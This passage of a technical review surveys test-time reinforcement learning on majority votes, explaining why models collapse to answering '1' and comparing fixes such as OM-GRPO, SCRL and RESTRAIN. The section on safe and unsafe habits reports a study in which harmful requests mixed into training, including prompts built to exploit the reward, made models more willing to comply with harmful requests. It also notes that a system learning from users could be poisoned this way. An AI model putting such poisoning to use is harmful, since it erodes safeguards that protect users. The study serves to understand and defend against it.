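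The share of MATH-500 problems that degraded also varied greatly between models. It was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already answered most of the problems reliably.

He and colleagues ran a test closer to the theory. They picked 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was almost always wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training then took each label from a vote of only eight answers, so a correct label could still win by chance. One or two labels were correct at a few early steps, but none were after 100 steps. One would expect this if the wrong answers' growing shares made a lucky correct vote less and less likely, although these problems also shared one model, so training on one could have affected the others.

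To measure how much variety a model's answers lose, Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, with eight rollouts per vote. They chose the problems so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Among problems where the rollouts were not nearly unanimous at the start and the model still gave readable answers, 66% to 79% had collapsed by step 200, meaning that at least 95% of the rollouts that gave an answer gave the same one.

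Single responses nevertheless improved, with pass@1 rising from 35.4% to 48.1%. But when a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 responses, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 52.6% after training. The fall is consistent with correct answers having disappeared, since the scoring model can only choose from the responses it is given, but it may also have scored the trained model's responses less accurately. Pass@32 after training was 56.1%, only eight points above pass@1. In runs with a bonus for rare answers, which prevented most of the collapse, pass@32 was 71.0% and pass@1 was 36.5%.

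## How a common answer spreads from one problem to others

Training on a single problem makes the model settle on whichever answer it preferred there. If this happened independently for each problem, a model trained on thousands of problems would settle on a separate answer for each, some right and some wrong, instead of answering "1" to nearly all of them. For one answer to take over, a preference has to spread from one problem to others. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one also changes its answers to others.

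### One answer, many votes

*Don't Peek at the Answer* explains the spread with a simple model of the network's last layer. When the model is about to write its final answer to question $x$, the score of answer $k$ is

$$\ell_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k$$

Here $h(x)$ is the network's internal summary of the question and the reasoning so far, and $w_k$ determines how that summary affects answer $k$. The constant $b_k$ is the same for every question, so if training raises it for the answer "1", that answer becomes more likely on all of them.

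With group normalisation, winning a vote with share $f$ raises an answer's constant by $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and losing that vote with share $c$ lowers it by $c\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$. Suppose that in a batch of 100 questions, "1" wins 10 votes with a 30% share each. On each of the other 90 questions it gets 2% of the rollouts, and some other answer wins with 30%. The constant for "1" then rises by about 3.4 in total, compared with 0.46 for an answer that wins one vote with a 30% share and appears nowhere else. Every vote that a popular guess wins raises the same constant, while votes won by correct answers raise many different constants, because correct answers mostly differ between questions.

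Many language models don't have explicit constants of this kind, but any part of $h(x)$ that stays the same across questions can have the same effect.

The paper proves that a model which always gives the same answer stays in that state, and that training returns it there after small deviations. It doesn't prove that training must lead there. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving a single answer to all inputs is an optimal solution to the majority-vote objective. There are many other optimal solutions. For example, a model whose samples all agree on each question, but whose answers differ between questions, also earns the maximum reward and gets no further updates once the program subtracts the mean reward.

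### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 competition-style problems. Accuracy on held-out problems at first rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell as the majority-vote reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering every prompt with incoherent text followed by a boxed "1". Training on the easier MATH set led to a similar decline, but only after more than two passes through the data.

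Repeated voting seems to be part of the cause. When the pseudo-labels came from the untrained model and stayed fixed, training remained stable and reached a similar accuracy.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The choice of model mattered more. Reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it stayed above 80% throughout for another 1.5B model that had already been trained on long reasoning examples.

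*Don't Peek at the Answer* has the clearest record of one answer spreading across problems. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems. As the share of rollouts answering "1" approached 100%, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 (out of 2, including one point for formatting), while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the true answers are "1", so the model was right only on those problems.

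One of the paper's examples shows that a model's final answer can contradict its reasoning. A model trained on majority votes was asked for the sum of two numbers. It correctly worked out that the sum was −5/3 and then wrote "Therefore, the answer is: 1".

Larger models can also decline. In the same paper, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% on a validation set and then fell to 75.1% over ten passes through the data. This decline is much milder and doesn't by itself show that the answers to different problems were converging.

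### Few problems are safer than many

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems, keeping the run at 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The smaller the set, the more often the model returned to each problem:

| Training problems | Average visits to each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
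| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

*Results from He and colleagues; the visits follow from the number of steps and the batch size.*

They repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds. The runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

With 16,384 problems, the damage on any one problem must have come mainly from updates on others, because the model saw most problems only once or twice and repeated votes had little chance to reinforce an answer. If feedback on single problems had caused the collapse, the smallest sets should have suffered most, since each of their problems went through hundreds of votes.

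He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorises its answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the original model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as large with 512. A twofold difference seems small when one model is stable and the other has collapsed, and it doesn't explain why training on more problems should change the model's general behaviour.

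When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem, yet accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that the votes became unanimous so quickly that the updates stopped before the model could learn to give one answer to all the problems. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the votes are divided, so the updates continue.

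### Ding's race between local and shared changes

Ding turned this idea into a model that can be solved. There are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The score of + minus the score of − on problem $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Only problem $i$ uses $u_i$, while all the problems share $v$, which could represent a preferred number or a habit of giving short answers. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each problem. If $F$ is the average update that a problem's own vote produces, as in the single-problem analysis, and $\eta$ is the step size, the scores change at the rate

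$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all the problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening. Its speed falls as $1/N$ because a given problem comes up less often in a larger set. The second term is the shared drift. Every problem contributes to it, so its speed doesn't depend on $N$.

The shared drift may start at zero. Suppose half the problems favour + with 62% probability and the other half favour − with 62%, so that their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance then moves every problem slightly towards +, the first half might favour + with 63% and the second half favour − with 61%. $F$ is about 0.061 at 63% and 0.052 at 61%, so the push towards + is now stronger than the push towards −, and the small shift grows.

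Among confident problems, the shift shrinks instead, because $F$ peaks near 79% and then declines. If the two sides start at 90% and move to 91% and 89%, the side at 91% has the weaker push, 0.067 compared with 0.076 for the side at 89%.

The outcome is therefore a race. While the problems are undecided, the shared preference grows. Sharpening eventually makes each problem confident enough to resist it, but this takes longer when there are more problems. By then the initial shift has grown by a factor of $e^\Lambda$, where

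$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

Here $a$ is the size of the initial score difference and $F^*\approx0.096$ is the peak of $F$. If the chance imbalance that starts the process has size $\delta$, it becomes large enough to overturn the minority's answers at roughly

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

problems. With $\lambda=0.1$ and answers that start at 62%, the shared shift roughly doubles when there are 128 problems. With 1,024 problems it grows about 190-fold.

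### Testing the model in simulation

Ding simulated this system with real sampling and three votes per problem, starting with a correct majority on 80% of the problems. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a 62% starting preference, the critical number was about 536. In runs well below that number, accuracy stayed near 80%. In runs well above it, the reward approached 1 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings could reach either outcome by chance, usually within the first 100 passes through the data.

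The figure of 536 is close to the range in which He and colleagues saw a change from stability to collapse, but the theory did not predict that range. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for their language model, and lowering it from 0.28 to 0.035 in the simulations raised the critical number from 60 to 5,750.

Other changes had these effects:

- Making the batch 16 times larger raised the critical number only 2.2-fold, from 355 to 765.
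- With GRPO, increasing the votes per problem from 3 to 16 raised it from 548 to 1,557.
- Adam, an optimiser closely related to the one that most of the language-model experiments use, tolerated about nine times as many problems as plain gradient descent.
- When every problem started above 79% confidence, no problem changed its answer in any run, even with ten times more training.

The last result fits an experiment by Shafayat and colleagues. They trained on the one-third of DAPO problems where the untrained model's votes agreed most, and saw no collapse in three passes. They warn that collapse could still happen with longer training.

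Sharing can also protect the model. In a real network, an update on problem $j$ moves the score of problem $i$ by an amount $K_{ij}$, which can vary between pairs. Ding considers a second kind of coupling, in which growing more confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to the others. All the problems then leave the vulnerable range sooner. If this coupling is strong enough, the theory predicts that no number of problems causes collapse, and simulations with up to 32,768 problems were consistent with this prediction.

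### Predictions for a small Transformer

Ding then trained a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a toy task. Given six digits, the network had to determine whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It trained first on true labels until it was 82% to 92% accurate, and then on its own majority votes.

The most convincing test removed the shared preference. One version of the network ran on both the original input and a copy with the two halves swapped, then subtracted one result from the other, which cancels any constant preference for one answer. None of the 168 runs with this network collapsed. Adding an adjustable constant to the output restored a strong shared preference and made 335 of 336 runs collapse. The ordinary network behaved more like the language models. In one setting, none of its six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed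 with 512 or more.

The theory did less well at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured the couplings and the initial confidence before training on votes, and used them to estimate the chance of collapse for 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems. The estimate fell on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, whereas always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%.

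The estimates were better at ranking runs by risk. In pairs of one run that collapsed and one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher estimated risk about 87% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from separating networks without a shared preference from the others. Among ordinary networks, the predictions were right in 67% of cases, whereas always predicting collapse would have been right in 81%. The predicted risks were also too low, averaging 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. For one ordinary network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared preference, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

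Part of the error arises because training changes the couplings. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. But the couplings of the ordinary networks changed much less, so this doesn't explain their unexpected collapses. Ding didn't test pretrained language models. The experiments are good evidence that a shared preference can cause collapse, but they don't establish a safe number of problems for any real model.

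### Why balanced answers can still be wrong

A natural way to keep all problems from drifting to one answer is to reward variety across the batch. Ding adds a bonus $\beta H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of + over the problems in the batch. The entropy $H$ is highest when + and − are equally common, so the bonus doesn't shift a balanced batch but pushes an unbalanced one back toward balance. It doesn't require variety within a problem, so each problem can still settle on its own answer.

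The theory predicts that a bonus weight $\beta$ above 0.5 always prevents collapse. In the simulations, no run collapsed at a weight of 0.5 or more, and accuracy stayed at about 78% for problems that started at 62% confidence. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight collapsed at a weight of 0.25, and none of 24 collapsed at 0.5 or more.

The Transformer's accuracy nevertheless fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. The trained networks gave + and − about equally often and with high confidence, but they followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums. An update can shift a network's answers to many problems together in more than one way. It might push half of them towards + and the other half towards −, which leaves the overall balance unchanged, so the bonus does not prevent it. When the bonus blocks the strongest shared shift, the next strongest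 can dominate instead.

The correct answers to mathematics problems aren't evenly distributed, so a bonus for spreading answers evenly would push even a perfect model away from the true distribution.

### Blocking updates to the answer tokens

*Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes a correction intended to keep a popular answer from spreading to other problems. Ordinary GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token, including the final answer. Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO) still uses the answers to calculate the reward and applies the advantage to the reasoning before the answer box, but it applies no update to the tokens inside the box. A popular answer such as "1" can then receive a high reward without the update directly raising the probability of writing "1" in the box.

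Separate measurements support targeting the answer tokens. During ordinary majority-vote training, the model's predictions for answer tokens diverged from the original model's much faster than its predictions for reasoning tokens. Reducing the update to the answer tokens to a quarter of its normal strength also kept training stable. At half strength, accuracy gradually declined, and at three quarters, it quickly collapsed.

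The full method makes two other changes. It replaces the all-or-nothing majority reward with the frequency of each answer. It also enlarges the vote by showing the model pairs of its own solutions and asking for a short final answer. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO without the mask | OM-GRPO | Answer key |
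|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

*Scores in per cent, from Don't Peek at the Answer.*

OM-GRPO scores within a point of training on true answers, and the mask accounts for 0.5 to 1.1 points of its score. That gain understates the mask's value in long runs, because the paper reports the best checkpoint for baselines that later collapsed, and choosing that checkpoint requires labelled validation problems. Over ten passes through the data, training remained stable with the mask and collapsed without it. With Qwen3-14B-Base, OM-GRPO's final accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 75.1% for ordinary majority voting.

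The paper also proves that, with masking, the reward no longer acts directly on the answer tokens. It presents this as a proof that masking prevents collapse across problems, but updates to the reasoning tokens still change the shared parameters, which also affect the answer. The rest of the argument is that changing a long chain of reasoning incurs a large KL penalty, which discourages such a collapse but does not rule it out.

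Nor does the mask correct a wrong pseudo-label. If most rollouts make the same mistake, OM-GRPO still reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper's test-time training results suggest that correct answers can still disappear from the samples. These are the pass@8 scores on AMC:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 56.6 | 49.4 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.4 | 31.3 | 41.0 |
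| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9 | 55.4 | 57.8 |

*Scores in per cent, from Don't Peek at the Answer.*

OM-GRPO lost fewer correct answers than majority voting on all three models, but on two of them pass@8 still ended below its starting value.

### When sharing helps

Because of the same sharing, training on one problem can improve the answers to another, even when the pseudo-label is wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 DAPO problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, its accuracy improved on both AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They plot the gains but don't state their size.

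Part of the gain may again come from complete, readable answers. Training on a wrong label may also make the model's sampling less erratic in general, which makes a single response more likely to be right on unseen problems where the correct answer is already the most common.

He and colleagues also looked for this effect in individual problems. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and in each case the answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. But the reward was the model's confidence instead of a vote, and the two test problems were favourable choices because the answers to both had already changed from wrong to right in an earlier experiment that trained on them directly.

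These results partly explain how TTRL can exceed the accuracy of its initial votes. For single responses to be more accurate than those votes, training must change which answer is most common on some problems.

In the running example, the wrong answer A starts with a score about 0.41 higher than the correct answer B's. If A is the label, one step of size 1 on this problem widens the gap by 0.38, so the gap shrinks only if updates on other problems narrow it by more than 0.38 per step. They could do this by weakening a type of mistake that leads to A or strengthening a method that leads to B. Once B overtook A, B would usually win the vote, and updates on this problem would start to favour it.

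Training on more problems gives the model more chances to learn something from one problem that helps with another, but it also gives an unhelpful shared preference more time to grow. Shafayat and colleagues found that majority votes were somewhat more accurate after test-time training than before it, and that the gain was larger on larger test sets. This fits the idea that training on one problem helps with others. A direct test would train a separate copy of the model on each problem and one copy on all of them together, then compare how many wrong majorities each method corrected.

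*Don't Peek at the Answer* tracked 3,795 problems on which none of the first eight rollouts was correct. During training with OM-GRPO, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of these successes would have come from repeated sampling alone, so the figure is an upper limit on what training contributed.

### Safe and unsafe habits

Majority voting can also strengthen preferences unrelated to mathematics. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful requests into the AMC problems used to train two small models with TTRL. An attacker could do something similar to a system that keeps learning from its users' questions.

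The effect of training depended mainly on how the model already responded. Training generally made it refuse more often if it usually refused, but if it usually complied, harmful responses stayed common or became slightly more common. Training on the mathematics problems alone left the rate of harmful responses roughly unchanged.

Khattar and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on refusals to the way TTRL extracts answers. Refusals tend to end in nearly the same words, so the program counts them as votes for one answer. Harmful responses differ from one another, so their votes are split among many answers. The program did not measure safety, and the vote favoured refusals because they were uniform.

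That protection failed against prompts designed to exploit the reward. Training on them made both models more likely to comply with harmful requests they had not been trained on. Every experiment with injected requests left the model less accurate at mathematics than ordinary TTRL did, whether the model had become safer or more harmful.

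## Giving less weight to unreliable votes

Masking the answer tokens slows the spread of a popular answer, but it doesn't change which answer wins a vote. Another group of corrections uses how the votes are divided to determine which labels to trust, which rollouts to train on, or how large an update to make. Because these methods rely mostly on the model's own answers, they are best suited to split votes. The running example, with the wrong answer A at 0.45, the correct answer B at 0.30 and 25 rare wrong answers at 0.01 each, is useful for checking their other effects.

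### Leaving out the answers in the middle

Yu and colleagues found that answers of medium frequency are the hardest to judge, and they based a method called DDRL (Debiased and Denoised test-time Reinforcement Learning) on this finding.

1. Sample 64 rollouts and take the most common answer as the label, as in TTRL.
2. Keep up to 16 rollouts that match the label.
3. Fill the remaining places, out of 32, with the rollouts whose answers appeared least often.
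4. Give the matching rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1, and update the model.
5. After the reinforcement learning ends, sample 128 new responses to each question, keep some that agree with the new majority, and fine-tune the model to imitate them.

Step 3 is meant to protect correct answers that lost the vote. In the running example, a typical group has 29 As, 19 Bs and 16 stray answers. The filter keeps 16 As and the strays, so on average only one or two B rollouts enter the update. In the simplified model with one score per answer, a step of size 1 then lowers B from 30% to 23%, compared with 19% under ordinary TTRL. B's share still falls because A's rises. The filter would protect a wrong runner-up in the same way.

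The filter is less strict with the label, since it never rejects a winning answer for having a middling share of the votes. When the vote is weak, it also keeps more of the winner's rollouts than a random choice would. If the winner has 13 of the 64 votes, all 13 rollouts stay, whereas a random half would include six or seven. In the simplified model, DDRL then raises the label's score by 0.44, compared with 0.40 for ordinary TTRL and 0.32 for fixed advantages without the filter. On weak votes, the filter therefore cancels the reduction that fixed advantages would bring.

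The paper adds the components one at a time. These are average scores over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500:

| Model | TTRL | With the filter | With fixed advantages too | With fine-tuning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.3 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

*Scores in per cent, from Yu and colleagues.*

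The largest gain is 7 points, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 5.9 of those points come from the final fine-tuning. That stage removes no bias, because it reinforces majority answers whether they are right or wrong, as the procedure of Huang and colleagues does. Continuing the reinforcement learning for about a tenth of its original length made little difference or lowered the scores, while three to five minutes of fine-tuning raised all three scores. The fine-tuning used a learning rate 20 times as high, and it probably brought single responses closer to the majority answer faster than reinforcement learning did. The paper doesn't test fine-tuning after ordinary TTRL, so we can't tell whether the filter and the fixed advantages contributed to the final score.

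Llama shows the reverse pattern, with the filter accounting for 3.4 points of its 4.5-point gain. However, its TTRL scores also match those Zuo and colleagues published, so the runs with and without the filter may not have used the same setup. On the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full DDRL raised the average from 63.9% to 65.3%.

### Withholding the label

Another option is to give no label when the vote is split, as Yan and colleagues do in SCRL (Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning). The most common answer becomes the label only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and exceeds the runner-up's share by more than 0.125. With 64 votes, it needs at least 24 votes and a lead of at least nine.

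The wrong answer, A, has a share of 0.45 and a lead of 0.15, so it passes both tests. The lead varies from group to group, and by the normal approximation A would pass in about 56% of groups of 64 and B in about 0.4%. SCRL therefore trains on the wrong label less often than TTRL, where A wins the vote in about 92% of groups. But when SCRL does accept a label on this question, the label is wrong more than 99% of the time, because B's rare wins are nearly all too narrow to pass.

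SCRL also assigns negative labels to answers it treats as wrong. An answer gets a negative label if its share of the votes is below 0.125 and the responses that gave it have at least average entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so higher entropy means more uncertainty. In the first rollouts of Qwen2.5-3B, correct responses had lower average entropy than incorrect ones on all four mathematics benchmarks tested. The gap was wider on AIME 2024 (0.208 compared with 0.288) than on MATH-500 (0.245 compared with 0.272).

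An answer with vote share $p$ gets a reward of $p$ if it is the label, $p-0.125$ if it has a negative label, and 0 otherwise. A small extra term favours low-entropy answers. GRPO then normalises these rewards within the group.

Because of that normalisation, the leader can gain even when the program withholds the label. Suppose the leader's label is withheld in the running example and all the stray answers get negative labels. If we ignore the entropy term, A and B have a reward of 0 and the strays have a reward of about −0.11. Normalised, these become advantages of +0.58 for A and B and −1.73 for the strays. A appears more often than B, so its score rises 1.5 times as much as B's. After one step of size 1, A rises from 45% to 49% while B stays at 30%. A's lead grows from 15 points to 19, which makes A more likely to pass the thresholds in the next vote.

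### What SCRL gained and lost

The following scores come from training with 32 votes per question:

| Model | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 | 68.2 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8 | 65.7 | 85.7 | 14.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 41.6 | 25.4 |

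*Pass@1 in per cent, from Yan and colleagues.*

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average gain is 7.7 points, but most of it comes from Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that draw heavily on physics. TTRL broke down on Minerva, and its score of 14.5% is the best it reached before the decline. Without Minerva, the average gain is 2.8 points. With 64 votes per question, the average gain is 7.9 points with Minerva and 1.9 without it. The gains on AIME 2025 amount to about two problems for the smaller model and three for the larger.

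Qwen2.5-3B lost two points on Minerva, and four points with 64 votes. Yan and colleagues explain that this model has too little physics knowledge to answer consistently, and that small differences in rounding or notation split the votes for a correct answer. The thresholds then reject too many labels, leaving few for training.

Without negative labels, withholding labels did not help. When Yan and colleagues removed the negative labels from Qwen2.5-3B's training, the model scored 1.2% on AIME 2025 and 37.7% on AMC, below TTRL on both. When they restored the negative labels but removed the thresholds, accepting every majority answer, it scored 3.9% on AIME 2025 and 41.8% on AMC, so the thresholds did not improve the AMC score.

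SCRL seems to preserve more of the model's variety. After training on AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B's pass@16 on AMC fell from 67.5% to 54.2% with TTRL and to 60.2% with SCRL. Both methods left fewer problems with a correct answer among the samples, but the drop was about half as large with SCRL.

### Sharing the reward among answers

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) samples 16 rollouts and treats each distinct answer as the label in turn, instead of choosing a single label. It computes a GRPO update for each answer and adds the updates together, giving more weight to answers with more votes.

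Suppose a group from the running example contains seven As, five Bs and four different strays. If the weights are proportional to the votes, the combined advantages are:

| Answer | Ordinary majority vote | Reward shared by vote share |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | +1.13 | +0.22 |
| B (correct) | −0.88 | +0.01 |
| Each stray | −0.88 | −0.40 |

B is no longer penalised, and A still gains, but much more slowly. The paper uses a bell-shaped curve instead of simple proportions, and the curve's width determines how much the most common answer dominates. At a width of zero, the method is the same as ordinary majority voting.

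RESTRAIN has a second rule for groups in which no answer gets three votes. It sets all the rewards to zero and gives every rollout an advantage of −1. The paper expects this to push the model towards other lines of reasoning. The average effect is different, because the penalty applies only to scattered votes. Before clipping, it moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{no answer gets three votes})$$

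The penalty makes scattered votes less likely, so it encourages the model to agree with itself. This happens because the penalized groups contain unusually few copies of the common answers. An answer with a probability of 15% appears an average of 2.4 times in a group of 16, but only about 1.4 times in groups where it appears at most twice. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the rarer answers, whether or not the common ones are right.

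The third rule gives less weight to questions on which the untrained model's votes were split. The program calculates these weights only once. When the researchers recalculated them during training, the model collapsed after about 100 steps. Fixed weights avoid a feedback loop in which growing agreement on a question gives it ever more influence. But they also give more weight to questions on which the model was confidently wrong from the start.

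After training with RESTRAIN on 14,000 problems from DAPO, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. It averaged 38.0% before training, 42.2% with TTRL and 51.4% with an answer key. Much of the gain comes from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the model scored 80.9% with RESTRAIN and 73.7% with the answer key. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 44.9% with RESTRAIN, 38.7% with TTRL and 46.9% with the answer key. A second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, averaged 35.8% on all six benchmarks with RESTRAIN, 30.6% with TTRL and 39.6% with the answer key.

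These results depend heavily on three settings:

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the weighting curve | 42.2 (at 0.25) | 51.0 (at 0.5) | 37.0 (at 1) |
| Size of the penalty | 44.0 (at 0.1) | 51.0 (at 1) | 39.1 (at 2) |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 42.5 (at 2) | 51.0 (at 3) | 43.0 (at 5) |

*Average scores in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base, from RESTRAIN.*

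Every neighbouring value scores at least seven points lower, which removes most or all of the advantage over TTRL. Finding such a narrow peak requires labelled problems, which a user of the method may not have. Setting the penalty to zero, so that the program ignores the weakest votes, gave an average of 41.7%, slightly below TTRL. This fits the SCRL experiment in which withholding labels was not enough.

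DDRL, SCRL and RESTRAIN have all been tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the results don't give a clear ranking. SCRL scored highest on AIME 2024 (21.9%) and RESTRAIN scored highest on AMC (40.0%). RESTRAIN's scores come from greedy decoding, while those for DDRL and SCRL are averages over 16 sampled responses.

### Smaller updates when the vote is split

Wang and colleagues keep the label but try to limit its influence when the vote is split. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, is a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each question, PC-Dr.DPO samples 32 responses and forms eight pairs, each with one response that matches the label and one that doesn't.

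Let $g$ be the amount by which the log-probability of the preferred response has risen, relative to that of the other response, since the start of the current update. The method uses

$$\nu=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1g}}$$

as a measure of how far the model already favours the preferred response. A pair's push on the model is proportional to $1-\nu$, so pairs that the model already ranks as the label requires have less effect. PC-Dr.DPO weights each pair by $\nu^{1/(2f)}$, where $f$ is the vote share. When $f$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to pairs with a high $\nu$, and the update shrinks.

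If one pair has a $\nu$ of 0.8 and another has a $\nu$ of 0.4, the weighted average of $1-\nu$ is 0.36 with a 90% vote and 0.26 with a 20% vote. The update is therefore about 28% smaller with the 20% vote.

With the paper's settings, the effect should usually be much weaker than that. At the first gradient step of an update, nothing has changed yet, so $\nu$ is one half for every pair and the weights are equal however the vote was split. Even a $\nu$ of 0.6 requires the preferred response to become about 57 times more likely relative to the other within a single update. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed the dependence on the vote share, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. Some of the larger drop may be chance, since it equals about three of the 83 AMC problems and the paper reports only one score per setting.

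Two other parts of the method can reinforce an answer that wins early. One changes how the program chooses the label after the first step. The program adds up how much the last update raised the log-probabilities of each answer's rollouts and picks the answer with the highest total. On AIME, each batch contains 24 of the 30 problems, so the last update will usually have included the same question, and this rule favours whichever answer was the label last time.

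The other part is a cache, which stores the rollouts for a question when they all agree. If the question later gets a different label, the program discards the new pairs and trains the model to reproduce the stored responses. The cache raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, apparently by preserving correct answers that the model would otherwise have lost. It also preserves a wrong answer if all the rollouts agreed on it.

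Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It scored higher in 18 of these and tied in four, and every method collapsed in the other two. It never beat the best competing method on AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark for most of the models. Its clearest successes were on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where some of the other methods broke down. On these questions, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. The comparison uses the final model from each run rather than its earlier peak, so the scores reflect any late collapse.

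### Penalising disagreement

In *TTPO*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from their measurements of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026, where the majority label was wrong on about 85% of the questions. On those questions, about 79% of the rollouts that disagreed with the label were also wrong. They conclude that penalising rollouts for disagreeing with the label is usually right even when the label is wrong.

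This is close to the lucky-hit argument and also depends on mistakes being scattered. In the running example, 55% of rollouts disagree with A. Correct answers make up 30 of those 55 percentage points, so the penalty would apply to more right answers than wrong ones.

Penalising disagreement with the label still reinforces the label. Giving 0 to rollouts that agree and $-a$ to those that disagree is the same as giving $+a$ to those that agree, then subtracting $a$ from every rollout's reward. As with fixed advantages, subtracting a constant has no effect on average. The penalty therefore moves the model in the same average direction as a reward for agreement, and the probability taken from the other answers goes to the label. TTPO differs somewhat because it penalises only half of the tokens in each rollout, chosen to include likely mistakes.

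For rollouts that agree with the label, TTPO instead uses distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher model's token probabilities along each rollout. Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a "thinking" mode that reasons at length first. TTPO generates the rollouts in the direct mode and trains that mode. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, run in thinking mode with the label in its prompt.

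With all of these parts, TTPO did better than TTRL on models of three sizes. The scores are averages over AIME 2026 and two other competitions:

| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0 | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 63.0 | 65.3 |

*Scores in per cent, from TTPO, using each run's best checkpoint.*

Most of the gain seems to come from the thinking mode, which is a far better source of answers than the vote. On AIME 2026, untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.8% with thinking and 8.8% without it. Distillation from a teacher given no label raised the thinking score to 45.7%. Giving the teacher the label raised it to 46.7%, and adding the penalty raised it to 48.9%. Together, the label and the penalty added the equivalent of about one more correct answer on the 30 problems.

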